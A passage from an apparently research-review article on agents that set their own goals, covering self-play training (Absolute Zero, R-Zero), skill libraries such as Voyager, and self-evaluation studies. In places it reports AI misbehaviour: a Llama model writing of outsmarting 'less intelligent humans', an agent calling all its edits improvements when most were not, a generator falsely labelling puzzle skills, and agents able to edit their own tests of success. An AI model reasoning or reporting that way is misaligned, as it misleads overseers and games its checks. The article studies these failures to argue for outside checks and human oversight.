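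*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) uses the same expert labels and reports precision of 77% to 89% for newer judges that generate text, but these judges recognised only 35% to 65% of the true successes. For an agent that trains itself, high precision usually matters more than finding every success. If 10% of attempts succeed and a judge accepts half of the successes and 1% of the failures, 15% of the attempts it accepts would be failures, compared with 47% for LMA3's judge. But the agent would lose half of its rare successes on hard goals. All the judges in the study were poor at detecting unwanted side effects, so an accepted attempt may have reached the goal but damaged something on the way.

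Raising an existing judge's threshold makes it stricter. In *VLAW* (2026), a model that judged videos of a robot too often called failed attempts successful when it simply answered yes or no. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced these false successes, though the check covered just 40 attempts. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robotics data, scored some attempts too high and others too low. It gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it should have placed it on, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer completely.

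Some disagreement about whether an agent met its goal will remain however good the models become, because a goal like "tidy up the kitchen" has no exact boundary. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), people who watched the same recordings of phone-using agents agreed 88.4% of the time, before discussing them, on whether the agent had succeeded.

### Have they fixed the lack of variety?

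Some later systems still use a language model for most steps in the loop. The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025) acts in 3D virtual worlds and uses Google's Gemini model to create tasks and score its attempts. It then trains on the scored attempts. It doesn't need access to the game's internal state, which OMNI-EPIC's tests depend on. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), agents write their own tasks and the code that evaluates the solutions.

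Others avoid the problem of judging by restricting what the model can propose. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to guide practice on 256 goals in a successor to Crafter, but the researchers wrote all 256, and the agent receives a reward exactly when it satisfies one. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a model generate goals for a given task, and often limits them to a set the agent can carry out. These agents choose among goals more intelligently than earlier agents did, but people decide in advance what the goals can be.

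A language model's advice on the order of goals may also add little. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) compared three ways of ordering goals in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Agents mastered 18 skills with an order chosen by hand, 16.3 with one from a language model and 16.7 with a random one. With only three runs each, the last two results are indistinguishable. In a simpler block-stacking world, where the paper says language models have strong prior knowledge, a model generated the goals, their tests and their order.

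None of this shows that a language model will keep finding new things to do on its own. Voyager, which explores Minecraft with frozen weights, had a rich world to draw on, and OMNI-EPIC compares each new task with an archive to avoid repetition. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) asked an agent in an open-ended environment to generate its own tasks, and the agent kept repeating the same ones. The paper attributes this to developers training models to solve one well-defined problem at a time, and proposes training them to choose tasks as well.

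## Training language models on tasks they set themselves

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models both to set tasks and to solve them. A model acting as the proposer writes a task. The same model or a copy of it then acts as the solver and attempts the task several times, and some procedure checks the answers. When training covers both roles, it makes the solver's successful answers more likely, along with the kinds of task that earned the proposer a reward. Researchers call this self-play, after the programs that mastered Go by playing against themselves. The rules of Go determine who has won, but when a model writes its own tasks, its designers need some other way to determine which answers are right and which tasks are worth setting.

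### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Python as the checker. A single model writes and solves small programming tasks. Each task has a program *p*, an input *i* and an output *o* = p(i), and the solver has to work out one of the three. For example, if the program returns the second-largest number in a list and the input is [4, 9, 2], the output is 4.

- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
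- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. Any list whose second-largest number is 4 counts as correct.
- Induction: the solver sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short message about the program, and writes a program that fits. The program must also work on the hidden half, so memorising the visible pairs is not enough.

Training repeats these steps:

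1. The prompt shows the model some of its earlier tasks and asks for a different one. The model writes a program and an input. For induction, it receives an existing program and writes new inputs and a message.
2. Python runs the program. The system drops the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer.
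3. The model attempts the task, and Python checks its answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
4. The proposer receives a reward that depends on how many attempts succeeded.
5. The learning algorithm updates the model's weights for both roles. It compares each reward only with others for the same role and type of task.

The process started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Checking answers with Python avoids the mistakes LMA3's judge could make in interpreting an attempt, but it works only for tasks whose answers a program can compute.

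Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written coding and mathematics problems. The table compares 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Human-written training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder version, before training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder version, after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
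| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero had the best average, but its lead in coding is tiny, and several models trained on human-written mathematics problems did better in mathematics. The models started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training problems. "None" refers only to the reinforcement learning, because the original model had already learned from a great deal of human-written text and code.

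Larger models gained more. Coder versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that uses human-written problems.

Training only the solver produced most of the improvement. With the ordinary 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the average rose from 39.8 to 46.8 when Zhao and colleagues trained both roles, and to 45.4 when they trained only the solver. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8.

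Training may mainly have made the model more reliable at things it could already do. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero models and their original versions many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better when only a few attempts counted. The original models did slightly better with many attempts, but that difference was not statistically significant. They argue that this kind of self-play can't lead to solutions that the original model had no chance of producing. They tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

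Zhao and colleagues also flagged troubling reasoning by the Llama model, which they call the "uh-oh moment". In one example, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They found several such passages and concluded that a system that sets its own tasks still needs human oversight. The passages are a reason to monitor these systems, but they don't show that setting its own tasks caused the model to reason this way. Showing that would require knowing how often the model writes such passages before training, or after training on tasks set by people.

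### A reward for difficulty

If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

r = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

Two successes in eight attempts give 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. One success gives 0.875, and seven give 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the largest reward to tasks that the solver almost always fails. Chance reduces this effect, because a very hard task will often produce eight failures and earn nothing. If the solver's true probability of success is *q*, the average reward over many sets of eight attempts is

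(1 − q) − (1 − q)^8,

which is highest, at about 0.65, when *q* is about 26%.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles a long number and returns the remainder after division by 4. The program always gives the same output, so it passes the checks. A solver that can't follow the arithmetic has to guess 0, 1, 2 or 3, and is right about a quarter of the time. If practice doesn't help, the task produces no learning progress, but it keeps earning a reward of 0.75 whenever two of eight attempts succeed. Its average reward is almost exactly the highest any task can have.

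| Success rate before and after practice | Proposer's reward after practice | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 25% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0% to 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 12.5% to 75% | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The abstract of *Absolute Zero* describes a model that proposes tasks to maximise its own learning progress. But the reward measures a task's difficulty at one moment, whereas MAGELLAN measures the change in competence. The proposer writes new programs instead of repeating one, but it could still favour a kind of task that teaches the solver nothing.

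Using difficulty still makes sense because it takes little compute to measure, and because tasks that the solver always fails or always solves usually teach it little. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a theoretical argument for aiming at 50% success. Under its assumptions, the gap between the solver and the best possible policy is at least *s*(1 − *s*)/(2β²), where *s* is the solver's success rate and β is a constant. This lower bound is largest when *s* is one half. But training doesn't necessarily close a large gap, as with the solver that guesses remainders, which stays far from the best policy.

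Experiments also suggest that a task's difficulty only partly indicates how useful it is for training. When Chae and colleagues changed Absolute Zero's reward to peak at 50% success, final accuracy fell by 2%. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains models on optimisation problems, found that a reward based on a problem's structure worked better than one based on success rates.

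*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to estimate what the solver would learn from a task. A gradient gives the direction in which training on an example would change the model's weights. CompassPlay calculates one gradient for the proposed task, g(x), and another for a set of reference problems, g_ref, and rewards the proposer with

r = cos(g(x), g_ref).

The reward is high when practising the task would change the weights in much the same direction as practising the reference problems. Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, it raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% in coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% in mathematics, over three runs each. The mathematics gain is less certain because those scores varied by several points between runs. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0% in mathematics, about the same as with the difficulty reward.

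A more direct method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and measures how much the copy improves on reference problems. In CompassPlay's version of SOAR, 20 steps took 109 GPU hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95.

In these coding experiments, CompassPlay's reference problems were 32 mathematics problems from an existing collection, so it measured progress towards a target that people had chosen. In an experiment on proving theorems, the reference problems were theorems that the solver had already proved. The proposer could see the theorem its reward was based on, and by the 75th round, 96% of the eligible tasks were close copies of that theorem. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

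### R-Zero takes a vote

R-Zero trains two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. It has no program that computes the correct answer. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label that the system treats as correct. The Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2|a − ½|,

where *a* is the share of answers that agree with the label, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. If five of the ten answers agree, the reward before the penalty is 1; if three agree, it is 0.6. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those for which between three and seven answers agree.

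Agreement is not the same as success. If six answers share the same mistake, R-Zero trains the Solver to repeat it. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from a stronger model, Google's Gemini. They also tried a version in which one model plays both roles. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which scored 42.6 in mathematics before training:

| Round | Two models: score | Two models: correct labels | One model: score | One model: correct labels |
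|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Both versions improved at first and then declined, but after four rounds they were still better than at the start. A separate check using GPT-4o as the judge found higher label accuracy, but it still fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, but the two-model version of Qwen3-4B was still improving when 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on self-written material may also reduce variety and reinforce the model's biases.

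### Writing the test, filling an archive and reusing skills

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, the model writes both the task and the test of success. As challenger, it tries out the tools in an environment such as an online shop's customer service system. It then writes an instruction, a program that checks whether someone has carried it out, an example solution and three failed solutions. The system keeps the task only if the example solution passes the check and all three failed solutions fail it. Only 5.2% of the proposed tasks meet this condition.

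Manual inspection of 50 attempts for each version of the filter shows why it needs both working and failed solutions. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks but favoured checks so lenient that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Adding failed solutions eliminated false successes from the sample. Many tasks were still unfair, such as an instruction to return one of a customer's latest orders without specifying which.

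Training Llama-3.1-8B on 800 of its own tasks raised its average success rate on existing tests from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model proposed tasks and judged the attempts without test code, reached 12.9%. Unlike Absolute Zero, this system trains only the solver, which the paper calls the executor, so the challenger doesn't learn to write better tasks.

*ACES* (2023) generates programming puzzles without changing the language model's weights. It keeps an archive with a cell for each combination of programming skills. It picks a target cell, shows the model puzzles from neighbouring cells, favouring difficult ones, and asks for a puzzle that fits the target. It discards puzzles that the solving model never solves. The examples in the archive therefore become more varied and difficult over time.

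*HERAKLES* (2025) describes an agent that uses goals it has mastered as steps towards other goals. A high-level policy breaks a goal into subgoals written in language, and a low-level policy carries them out. Once the agent masters the goal, it trains the low-level policy to perform the whole sequence as a single skill. If making a pickaxe takes 20 actions, for example, the agent can later treat it as one step towards mining iron. HERAKLES assumes that some other mechanism has already supplied the goals and their reward functions.

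### Do the gains last?

In principle, the tasks should keep getting harder. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies the same setup to agents that search for information, explains that easy questions earn the proposer less reward as the solver improves, so the proposer has a reason to write more complex ones. Absolute Zero's larger models were still improving on the types of task used in training after 200 steps, while the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off.

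Systems that rely on voting have more trouble. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35% by the fifth round, as the questions became harder. Another way of checking answers did better but also declined. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps majority voting but filters out questions on which the vote was ambiguous. It also describes an earlier method that produced gains at first but collapsed in longer runs, and a similar filter only delayed that collapse.

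This kind of filter can't catch mistakes on which every answer agrees. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions about videos, using labels produced by running a program. Majority voting would have given the wrong label to 52.5% of 7,420 groups of answers, and in 14.8% of the groups all eight answers chose the same wrong option. Trained with the program's labels, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 25.9% to 42.8% accuracy on 128 held-out questions. *J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge to the challenger and solver and trains all three, so the standard of success can also change during training.

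Checking the tasks may matter more than the details of the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared seven training arrangements on two kinds of programming task. Removing the check that keeps invalid tasks out of the training data led to irreversible collapse regardless of the reward. The collapse was faster when the proposer's reward used correct answers but the solver's reward relied on the model's own signals.

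### When new tasks repeat old skills

Valid tasks can still become repetitive. Removing R-Zero's penalty for similar questions lowered its mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8, so variety helps. But *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways such a penalty can fail. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to old themes in later rounds. It also compares wording, not the skill a question requires. A question about filling a tank and one about a train journey can share few words but require the same division.

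*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer stagnates early in training, around when the solver stops improving much. Standard measures of diversity did not detect the stagnation. The timing is consistent with repetitive tasks holding the solver back, but it doesn't establish which causes which.

A measure of skills can also mislead if it depends on a language model's labels. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports an experiment in which ACES started with only three puzzles. The generator began to output false claims that its puzzles required certain skills, and the labelling model labelled the puzzles accordingly. Most of the archive's cells filled up, so the puzzles looked much more varied than they were.

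These problems are harder to solve where no program can check the answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that a proposer there tends to return to familiar, neatly structured tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as ones with subtle metaphors. The proposer also can't estimate how difficult its tasks are, because there is no agreed success rate.

### Are these systems autotelic?

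To count as autotelic, an agent has to generate its goals, including their tests of success, and learn to master them.

| System | Source of the tasks | Test of success | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model, in three fixed formats | Python and a fixed rule | One model's, for both roles |
| R-Zero | A trained Challenger | The Solver's majority vote | Both models' |
| Self-Challenging agents | An untrained challenger | Code written with each task | The executor's |
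| ACES | A model aiming at chosen skills | At least one successful solution | None |
| HERAKLES | Outside the system | Supplied reward functions | The policies' |

Absolute Zero meets much of the definition because it writes its own tasks, attempts them and changes its weights in response. Its designers chose the three task formats, the rule for comparing answers and the proposer's reward. It can therefore keep writing new programs and predicting what they do, but it can't decide to make a program faster or easier to read. Like the robot arm that picks spots on a table, it chooses its own goals only within the types its designers set.

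R-Zero is similar, but it marks an answer correct if it matches the Solver's most common answer, so the Solver can master a goal by making the same mistake more consistently. ACES calls its method autotelic because it chooses which combination of skills to target. The method stores the puzzles it generates in an archive but doesn't train the model that writes them. HERAKLES learns to master goals but doesn't generate them.

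Self-Challenging agents write both the instruction and the test for each goal, which gives them more freedom in that respect than Absolute Zero. But their challenger isn't trained to choose tasks that would help the executor learn. Absolute Zero does train its proposer to choose tasks, though only by difficulty and within formats that people designed.

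## Agents whose weights stay frozen while they pursue their own goals

Absolute Zero changes the model's weights after each round of tasks, but most language-model agents in everyday use keep the same weights after deployment, however many tasks they complete.

An agent with frozen weights can easily set itself a goal, but it is less clear what the agent gains from pursuing one. Colas and colleagues define a skill as a goal together with a policy for reaching it, so an agent acquires skills only if its policy changes. If an agent with frozen weights saves nothing and restarts from the same prompt, its policy stays the same, and it gets no better at reaching a goal however many times it tries.

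*Memento-Skills* (2026) argues that such an agent can still learn if it has a memory, because its actions depend on what the model reads as well as on its weights. In symbols,

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c),

where M is the memory, μ is the probability of retrieving item *c* from it in situation *s*, and p is the probability that the model takes action *a* after reading that item. Only p stays fixed.

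Suppose an agent has one note about exporting a spreadsheet, and it picks the right command 20% of the time when it uses that note. It then stores a better note that would make it right 90% of the time. If it retrieves the new note in four cases out of five and the old one otherwise, its success rate rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. If it retrieves the new note only one time in ten, the rate is 27%.

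Some autotelic robots already worked like this. The humanoid with the two joysticks, for example, looked up its stored movements. Colas and colleagues note that such systems often generalise poorly.

### Context, notes, skills and code

The simplest memory is the context, the text the model is currently reading. It can hold everything that has happened in a run, including exact error messages, but it disappears when the run ends. In long runs it fills up, and the software replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on the agent's behaviour. An agent could therefore keep pursuing its goal after losing a limit on how it may do so.

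Notes in a file carry over from one run to the next, and a person can read and correct them. But they contain only what the agent wrote down, and they help only if the agent reads them at the right moment.

A stored skill is a reusable procedure, written as instructions or as a program. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such skills, also requires each one to include the conditions in which it applies, a rule for when to stop, and a standard way to call it. Storing a procedure preserves it exactly, and adding one skill doesn't damage another, whereas training a single network on several skills can. However, the agent has to find the right skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents often failed to load suitable human-written skills that were directly available, and did worse when they had to search a collection of 34,000. They did little better with only general-purpose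 skills than with none.

An agent that can edit files may also be able to change the program that runs it, including its prompt and tools. For example, it could add an instruction to check the list of finished tasks before choosing a new one. The instruction would apply to every later run without the agent having to remember it, but any mistake in it would carry over too. If the agent can edit its own test of success, it can also make the test easier to pass without getting better at reaching its goals.

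### Voyager and its library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a way to build up skills in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools with no fixed objective.

1. Propose. The prompt tells GPT-4 to discover as many diverse things as possible, but not to choose anything too hard yet. It also lists the agent's possessions, surroundings, and completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 then proposes the next task.
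2. Retrieve. The system finds the five stored programs whose descriptions best match the situation and a rough plan for the task.
3. Write and run. GPT-4 writes a program, which can build on the stored ones. If it fails, the error goes back into the prompt. When GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in the game, the error led it to make a wooden axe instead.
4. Check. A separate call to GPT-4 reads the agent's state and decides whether the task is complete. If not, it suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
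5. Store. A program that passes the check goes into the library with a description.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It found 93% fewer items when its tasks were chosen at random, since many tasks are too hard if the agent attempts them out of order. Removing the self-check reduced the number of items by 73%. Without the library, the agent made good progress at first but then levelled off. Voyager also found 5.7 times as many items when the frozen model writing its programs was GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5.

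To test whether the library was useful after this practice, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four tasks it had not seen. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, an agent that breaks a task into smaller ones. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 rounds. The table gives the average number of rounds, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

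| Task | Voyager with library | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | None (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

The library Voyager built was useful even to a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed every attempt without it. For Voyager itself, the library mainly reduced the number of rounds needed, by between 22% and 47%. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. Three attempts per task are too few to measure the reductions precisely, although Voyager needed fewer rounds with the library on every task.

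### Skills written before any practice

Voyager stores a program only after running it and checking the result. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents that wrote skills before attempting the task. Programs check the results of its 87 tasks, which include analysing flood risk and repairing software. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of the tasks without skills, 61.2% with human-written skills and 34.9% with skills it had written itself. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse with their own skills than with none, by 11.3 and 11.5 percentage points.

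Li and colleagues examined some of the attempts to find out why. In 10 of 12 attempts by the GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents, the agent never opened the skills it had written. In other cases, the agent spent effort on writing skills instead of on the task, or followed its own wrong instructions without questioning them.

Failure to open the skills can't be the whole explanation. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment tasks, agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of episodes (excluding one model), but the skills rarely improved accuracy. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) also found little benefit from self-written skills on financial tasks. They raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.371, a gain that could be due to chance, while human-written skills raised it to 0.528.

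An agent gains no new information by writing down what it already knows, but it can gain some from practice if it learns from what happened. The agent in *What to Practice Next?* (2026), for example, analyses its failed attempts and suggests new skills to store. Automatic methods can also produce good skills. On SkillsBench tasks, *Skill∞* (2026) reports pass rates of 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with ordinary self-written skills, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with skills optimised by its own method. None of these studies let the agent choose what to practise.

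### Calculators and palindrome checkers

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool's *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* let the agent choose its own goals. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and could write and run code. It also had tools to list, read and write files. Its short-term memory held everything from the current run and was then erased, but it could save anything to a file that served as its long-term memory.

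Before each run, the agent generated a task. If a user had suggested one, the agent could accept, change or replace it; otherwise it had to invent one, taking its long-term memory into account. The prompt encouraged it to be curious, explore its files and record its progress.

The agent reliably followed detailed instructions from users, such as reading a task from one file and writing the answer to another. It did badly on vague requests, sometimes because it gave up too early. It also failed to answer questions about itself, although it could answer the same questions when the user asked about "the agent" in the code. It did not recognize the program in its folder as itself, which would make it hard for such an agent to improve its own code deliberately.

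When free to choose its own tasks, the agent solved them very well, but they were unambitious. It made a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs to check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes. It also made several programs to check for perfect numbers and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the model's training data, where such exercises are common.

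Many of the agent's repeated tasks came from gaps in its notes. Sometimes it did not record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result but not the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. Similarly, when a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice but soon lost the request because it had not saved it. Training could have built the feedback into the weights, but this agent's weights were frozen, so it had to decide to save the feedback in its notes.

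All these observations are qualitative. The paper doesn't report how often the agent repeated itself or compare its performance before and after practice. The results also come from one small model, and larger models given longer runs without a task may behave differently.

### When an agent approves its own work

An agent that stores its successes has to recognise them. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a preliminary draft of a small pilot study, Park and Choi (2026) measured how well an agent does this. They chose the agent's goal themselves.

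The agent edited a website to increase signups. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors would sign up, based on four features of the site, such as the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator. If an evaluator accepted the edit, the agent continued from the new version; if not, the site returned to the last accepted version. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, each in three runs of six edits:

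- The agent's own verdict.
- A stronger model that read the site's files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject edits unless there was evidence for them, and warned that decorative additions could reduce signups.
- An outside check that accepted an edit only if simulated signups rose.

The site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Edits accepted that did not raise signups | Edits accepted that did | Average peak | Average at the end |
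|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that all 54 of its edits were improvements, but 56% of them failed to raise signups. In one run where it judged its own work, its first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. Signups then fell to 91 after it added recommendations from other users and an email field to the front page, but it counted all six edits as progress.

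The stronger model accepted a new banner and list of benefits that reduced signups by 23, and rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups. The percentages come from only 18 edits, so its apparent ability to tell good edits from bad ones could be chance. The outside check's perfect scores follow from its rule.

In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check from the files, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model never accepted a useless edit, but when the agent judged its own edits, half of those it accepted achieved nothing. A good judge therefore seems not to need an outside check when it can see the evidence. Voyager's self-check is closer to this second task, because the agent's inventory shows whether it has made a pickaxe, while a self-set goal such as "write a useful tool" is closer to the first.

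Park and Choi also tried an outside check that showed the agent only whether the edit was accepted, not the signup figures. The site ended with 110.0 signups on average, about the same as when the agent saw the figures. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from refusing bad edits, not from giving the agent more information.

The size of these effects depends on how Park and Choi programmed the simulated visitors. Their outside check also wrongly rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which raised signups but let in unverified accounts. The stronger model rejected that edit for this reason.

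### Does a growing memory count as learning?

One answer is that an agent learns when its memory and skills grow, even if its weights don't change. The definition of competence doesn't specify where the agent stores what it has learned. If Voyager can make a compass sooner because of programs it wrote earlier, practice has made it more competent. Deleting its library of programs would undo this improvement, but restoring an old copy of the weights would also undo training.

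The opposing answer is that an agent's memory can grow without changing its competence, in which case the agent is only setting goals. When Nachkov and colleagues' agent recorded that it had made a palindrome checker, the note could affect which task it chose next. But the agent already solved such tasks very well, so the note probably didn't make any goal easier to reach. Its learning progress would therefore have been close to zero, even though its behaviour changed.

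The first answer fits Voyager better, and the second fits Nachkov and colleagues' agent better. We can't tell which applies to a new agent by counting its notes or skills, because the agents in SkillsBench accumulated skills and did worse.

### A test on new goals

A better way to settle it is to ask whether the same agent does better on new, related goals after its self-set practice than without it. For *n* test goals, the average gain is

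gain = (1/n) Σ [C_M(g) − C_0(g)],

where C_M(g) is the agent's competence at goal *g* with the memory from its practice, and C_0(g) is its competence with an empty memory. The weights, tools and number of attempts must be the same in both conditions.

Colas and colleagues list performance on later tasks as one way to evaluate autotelic agents, but only as a proxy, because agents that set their own goals aren't practicing for any particular future task. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) describes a similar framework for language-model agents, in which experience with earlier tasks affects how the agent solves later ones.

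The test goals have to differ from the ones the agent practised. The most successful self-written skill that Li and colleagues examined listed the exact parts of a web page that the test would check, so it was an answer key for that task. Experimenters should also score the results with an outside check and keep the agent's memory fixed during the test, as *Learning on the Job* does, so that the agent can't learn from the test goals.

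Voyager's experiment in a new world comes close to this test. The agent's library added only one success in 12 attempts when each attempt was limited to 50 rounds, because the agent could nearly always do the tasks without it. The gain in speed is much clearer, so the test should either measure speed or allow fewer rounds.

A third group of agents should practise for the same time on goals that someone else chose. Without this group, a gain would show that practice helped, but not that it helped for agents to choose their own goals. Voyager's comparison with random tasks can't replace this group, because it counted the items found during practice and didn't measure how well the agent did afterwards.

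## Systems that write their own research questions and capability tests

An agent that practises making compasses is supposed to get better at it, but some systems set themselves goals to find something out. These systems write a test or a research question, work on it and keep the answer, but they don't train on the results. They should therefore be judged by whether their answers are true and their questions were worth asking, rather than by learning progress.

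### One model examines another

People usually learn what a new language model can do by trying things on it, so they miss whatever they don't think to try. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) gave this job to a model they call the "scientist", which examines a "subject" model. The same model can play both roles. The scientist writes task families, each with a description of a capability, several examples with different data, instructions for the subject and code that scores the answers.

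1. Sample. The system keeps an archive of task families, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". It shows the scientist a random selection.
2. Propose. The scientist writes a new family and corrects its own errors. It also checks how easily the subject solves the task, and adjusts the difficulty.
3. Filter. The system finds the most similar families in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new", a filter much like OMNI's test of interest.
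4. Test. The subject attempts the tasks several times. A program scores answers that are simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
5. Record. The family goes into the archive. If the subject solved it consistently, it counts as a capability, and if the subject failed consistently, as a failure.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including Sudoku, debugging and interpreting legal texts. At the end, about one in five proposals still passed the novelty filter.

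GPT-4o solved a 17-clue version of the logic puzzle known as Einstein's riddle, and Lu and colleagues could not find that version online. But the model got three arithmetic operations in a row wrong.

Another of the reported failures is less convincing. GPT-4o had to take the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", reverse the order of the words, capitalise each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer still contained "Dog". But the second step had already capitalised the word, so a program that followed the steps literally would have found no "dog" to replace and produced the same answer. One of the reported successes has a similar problem. Read literally, the task describes a solid that is 7 units high from the front and 5 from the side. GPT-4o got credit for a pyramid with a height of 3 units and a total height of 5. Both results may reflect flaws in the tasks rather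 than the model's ability.

Lu and colleagues checked the tasks and scores with an online survey, whose participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scores agreed fairly well with the participants' scores (F1 = 0.86), but the judge was slightly too lenient, and agreement was lowest on tasks that people rated very difficult. The method is therefore least reliable near the limits of a model's abilities, where testing could be most informative. Because GPT-4o dates from 2024, these results are evidence about the method rather than about what current models can do.

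### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), uses a similar archive to generate research ideas. It does research in machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. Cong Lu, Hu and Clune worked on both projects.

A person specifies a subfield, and a language model then proposes ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. In the version that starts from human-written code, new ideas are variations or extensions of those already in the archive, and the model scores each one from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. This search only checks whether an idea is new, so the system relies on the model's own scores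 to judge whether it is worth pursuing.

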